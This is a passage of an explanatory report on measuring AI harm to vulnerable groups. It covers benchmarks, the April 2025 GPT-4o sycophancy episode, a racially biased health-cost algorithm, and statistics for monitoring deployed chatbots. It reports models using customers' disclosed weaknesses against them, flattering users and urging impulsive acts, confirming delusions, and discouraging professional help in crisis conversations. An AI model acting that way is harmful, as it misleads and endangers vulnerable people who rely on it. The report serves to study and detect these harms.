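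These figures show that many newer models will use a customer's disclosed weakness against them without any training to do so. The figures are counts of the arguments that assistants used, so they don't show that vulnerable customers were more likely than others to get the worse recommendation, or that anyone took it.

The study also suggests that model judges, which most of these tests rely on, can be unreliable. Language models not trained for the task identified exploitative replies with an average accuracy of at most 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

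### Scoring the worst answers

Testers can also look at a chatbot's worst answers instead of its average. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. If h stands for each of these four scores, the answer's total risk is

L = −[sum of ln(1 − h)]

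This gives extra weight to severe failures. Four scores of 0.2 total 0.89, while one score of 0.8 and three zeros total 1.61. For each model, Abhishek and colleagues report the average risk over all prompts and over the worst 5%. Kallus applied the same kind of tail average to treatment effects. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average risk | Average risk on the worst 5% of prompts | Share of total risk from those prompts |
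|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

Ranking the 11 models by their worst 5% instead of their average risk hardly changes the order. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and they are close on both measures. Abhishek and colleagues say that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their table contains no such pair. The highest average risk is almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest score for the worst 5% is only five times the lowest.

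Kempermann and colleagues' three models also rank in the same order whether the judge sees no profile or the profile of a highly vulnerable user. In both studies, the average was a good guide to which model was safer but not to how unsafe that model could be. The table also suggests that a few prompts matter more as models improve, since about 45 prompts accounted for more than half of the safest model's measured risk.

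SHARP's worst 5% consists of prompts rather than people. Because SHARP has no user profiles, it can't reveal when a question that is harmless for almost everyone else may lead to unsafe advice for a vulnerable user. It also scores a refusal as low risk, even if the person needed help. Two of the three judges were among the models tested, although removing any one judge changed the ranking very little.

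### Benchmarks for particular kinds of user

Some newer benchmarks focus on a single vulnerable group. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, created six simulated people, from teenagers to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. They collected 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with two companion apps and four general chatbots. A judge model counted harmful behaviors, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or discouraging professional help.

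GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, averaging 2.1 and 1.4 harmful behaviors per conversation, but each had at least one in nearly half of its conversations. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged between 12 and 17 depending on app and character, and the general chatbot Grok 4.3 averaged 12. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but not how the judge applied them.

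If such crises are rare, these failures would barely show up in a test on the general population. But every simulated user was in crisis, so the benchmark can't show whether the chatbots treat people in crisis worse than other users.

*GrandGuard* (2026) does similar work for older people, listing 50 types of risk. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) varies what a chatbot remembers about its user, and warns that a harmless personal history can make a dangerous request look legitimate. More context can therefore make a chatbot less safe, even though it improved the advice in Kempermann and colleagues' test.

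### What simulated users leave out

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models simulating users on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately. Tests that rely on simulated users may therefore be least accurate for groups that already face a higher risk of poor service. Both studies used practical tasks such as online shopping, so the errors could be larger or smaller for health advice.

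Even a perfectly realistic simulated user can't show how many real users are like it. Kempermann and colleagues used equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-vulnerability profiles. This is sensible for comparing the groups but doesn't provide an estimate of how many people receive unsafe advice. The donated ChatGPT conversations come closer to providing one, but people who are willing to sell their chat history may differ from those who aren't.

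Testers also have to decide what a simulated user discloses. Many people told Kempermann and colleagues that they would mention their health when asking about diet, but someone who is ashamed of an eating disorder, or doesn't think it relevant, might leave it out.

These tests can find unsafe answers and show which users are most at risk from them. But an unsafe answer harms only someone who acts on it, and none of the tests measures what people do with the advice or how they would have fared without the chatbot. Establishing subgroup harm would take a randomized trial like the one in Kenya.

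## What monitoring of deployed systems has revealed

After releasing a system, a company can see what people ask, what the system answers and sometimes what happens to those people afterwards. These records have revealed failures that pre-release tests missed, but they have rarely shown whether a particular group ended up worse off than it would have been without the system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

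On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a subgroup of one user in a thousand would have been 500,000 people.

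Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, a decision it now says was wrong.

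The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A more flattering model could do better on all three. The update had also added users' ratings to the training rewards, so the test partly measured the approval the model was trained to earn, and a larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely.

Breaking the ratings down by group might not have helped either, because the users most at risk from a sycophantic model could have been the ones who rated it most highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

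The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's tests did not measure the harm. OpenAI published no outcomes by group and no comparison with users who kept the old version, so the episode does not show a measured loss in any particular group. The company reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, which is one way the effects could have differed between users.

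OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests, which protect against a repeat of the same failure. It also says it will block a release over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good. This policy could matter more than the tests for failures that nobody has yet thought to measure, if the company is willing to delay a popular update because a few testers are uneasy.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

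*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill:

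E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, White]

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The cost predictions were almost equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who monitored the accuracy of the cost predictions by race could have missed the problem for years.

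Obermeyer and colleagues estimated who lost places by simulating the replacement of White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model would probably change that share less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can be given in advance. The researchers also trained three models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

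| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all chronic conditions | Top 3%'s share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the program, and the selected patients accounted for more of the total illness. The model that predicted cost would still have scored better on a test of finding expensive patients.

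Doctors could have corrected the algorithm's choices, but their decisions barely changed the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2%, and it would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The audit showed that the program was giving scarce places to healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients, contrary to its stated purpose. It relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. It also doesn't show how Black patients would have fared without the algorithm, since doctors working alone might have enrolled more or fewer of them.

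The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the model to predict a mix of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, so it doesn't show how much patients' care improved.

The researchers could do this audit because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated ChatGPT conversations is a more recent outside audit of a deployed system, but it had no data on health outcomes. Other researchers have worked on finding bias earlier, including Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), whose *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health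 Care* presents a metric for finding it in the training data. Routine checks after release have been slower to develop. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for assessing whether deployed models worsen health disparities.

### Rare conversations, large numbers of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying the estimated shares by that figure gives the approximate number of people who show these signs each week.

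| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so their counts can't be added up. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares hadn't changed, the count in the first row would have grown to about 630,000 people and the count in each of the others to about 1.35 million.

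Small detection errors can greatly change such figures. Suppose 0.025% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users would flag 0.07% of all users, most of them by mistake. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The company also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate responses by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. But it doesn't give the rate in real use before or after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the 560,000 people got a poor answer. Its test scores don't show that rate either, because OpenAI chose hard cases for those tests.

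Before release, OpenAI used real conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate what proportion of all GPT-5.5 outputs would break OpenAI's content rules. This estimate is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark of hard cases, but a proportion of all outputs doesn't show which users receive the ones that break the rules.

In an Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025, with a tool that gives researchers summaries instead of transcripts. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusional belief. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In the study, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user acting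 on a false belief. Both percentages are shares of conversations, not of users.

The classifier rated cases as none, mild, moderate or severe, and was within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time. This leaves room for substantial error in a category this rare, because a difference of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. If the share of technical conversations grows, the overall rate can fall even as the rate for people seeking personal advice rises. For example, if 80% of a chatbot's conversations are technical, with a problem rate of 0.5%, and 20% are personal, with a rate of 6%, the overall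 rate is 1.6%. If the personal rate then rises to 8% while technical conversations grow to 90% of the total, the overall rate falls to 1.25%.

### Why a rate among users is not an effect

Some of the 560,000 people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania even if ChatGPT had never existed, so OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether the chatbot adds more cases than it prevents. If 0.05% of users would have shown these signs anyway, it adds 160,000 cases a week, but if 0.09% would have, it prevents 160,000.

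Comparing heavy chatbot users with light users doesn't settle whether heavy use causes illness. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, since heavy use may also be a symptom.

Medical records have the same limitation. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or 0.013%. The total includes patients who never used a chatbot, and the study could find only cases that clinicians had written down, so this figure isn't the risk to a chatbot user. The chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and rarely seemed to set off new ones.

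Of the 28 patients, 61% were having their first psychotic episode. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that this share was significantly higher than in either comparison group: 28 patients with delusions about AI but no record of using it, and 17 whose chatbot use seemed neutral. First episodes are most common in young adults, who may also use chatbots more. That could explain the difference from the first comparison group but not from the second, whose members also used chatbots. People in a first episode are therefore a sensible group to monitor, although the numbers are small and come from one hospital.

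The timing of the cases is weaker evidence. Twenty-four of the 28 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period also came after the release, and ChatGPT's user numbers were growing quickly, so most of the cases would probably have come after it even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

A Danish study screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 cases of apparent harm from chatbots, according to Neuroscience News. That is about 0.07%, five times the share in the Vanderbilt study, but the two studies count different things and both depend on what clinicians chose to note.

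Monitoring only people with a known diagnosis could miss many cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of mental health harm from users and people close to them, and only 32.4% reported a previous mental illness. People volunteered these accounts, so the sample can't measure how common such harm is.

Monitoring single conversations could also miss cases, because any one conversation could easily be rated mild. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusional spirals. They had exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, an average of 250 per person.

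### Keeping a comparison group after release

A company can estimate how a new version changes a rate by releasing it in stages and keeping a *holdout*, a randomly chosen set of users who stay on the old version for a while. News events, seasons and changes in who uses the product then affect both sets of users equally. Without a holdout, trends are hard to interpret. In ratings data from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues saw troubling conversations become more common, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They couldn't tell whether the models caused the increase or whether different people had started leaving ratings.

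Detecting a change in rare events requires comparing many users. Suppose a new version raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. By the sample-size formula for trials, a company would need about 1.2 million users, half of them in the holdout, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI could easily do this, but if the rise were confined to a group making up 1% of users, a random sample would need about 120 million people to include enough of that group. False positives make the rise even harder to detect. With the imperfect detector described above, a rise of a fifth in real cases would lift the flagged share only from 0.07% to 0.074%, and detecting that among all users would take about 14 million people.

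A smaller holdout lets more patients in the larger group benefit from the AI system, but it exposes more of the smaller group to harm before anyone notices. The hospital from the earlier sections needs about 4,900 patients to detect the smaller group's 12-point loss if it withholds the system from half of them, and about 12,900 if it withholds the system from only a tenth.

Companies want to check results as they come in, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a company runs a 5% significance test every week for a year on all the data so far, it has about a 32% chance of getting at least one "significant" result for a group that the system doesn't affect. With 20 such unaffected groups, about six would trigger a result, and about three of those would look like harm.

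One standard solution is to keep a running score that stays valid however often anyone looks. The hospital starts the smaller group's score at 1. After each patient treated with the AI, it multiplies the score by the probability of that patient's outcome if the recovery rate has fallen to 58%, divided by its probability if the rate is still 70%:

- If the patient recovers, multiply by 0.58/0.70, or about 0.83.
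- If the patient doesn't recover, multiply by 0.42/0.30, or 1.4.

If the true rate is still 70%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate has fallen to 58%, the score reaches 20 after about 100 patients from the group, on average. To monitor 20 groups at once with the same overall protection against false alarms, the hospital would wait for a score of 400, which takes about 190 patients from the harmed group.

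Monitoring the score is much faster than running a trial, mainly because it treats the 70% baseline as known. But if the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the score will rise even if the AI is harmless. The hospital can use the score as an early warning, then check whether patients in the holdout, who are treated without the AI, are also doing worse.

Some harms take months to appear, and by then the company may have replaced the version that caused them. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an effect that takes six months to develop would span two or three versions. Comparing newer versions with a holdout group of users who stay on the old one can show the updates' combined effect, though not which update was responsible. It can also reveal losses that add up over several updates, even if each is too small to detect in that update's own test. But people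 in the holdout also miss improvements, including safety fixes, so a company shouldn't keep them on a version it knows to be dangerous.

The company has to keep following people who stop using the product. As Sharma and colleagues point out, someone who acts on a chatbot's advice and regrets it may never come back to say so.

Privacy limits which groups a company can monitor. Few users would want a chatbot company to keep a list of people with a history of psychosis. The company could instead have a model infer vulnerability from conversations and report only group totals, much as Anthropic's tool does. The model should use messages sent before the new version's release, because the new version may change what people reveal. Labeling errors also make the harm look smaller than it is. If half the patients labeled as members of the hospital's smaller group belonged to the larger one, the loss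 would look like 4.5 points, as it did with the shared marker, and detecting it would take about 16,900 patients.

Another option is a panel of volunteers who share their diagnoses with independent researchers. The researchers then give the company only averages. Volunteers may not be typical users, but the comparison within the panel is fair if each volunteer is randomly assigned a version of the system. A panel also needs far fewer people than a search through all users. If 10% of volunteers with a history of psychosis would normally relapse during the study, a panel of about 3,500 of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%.
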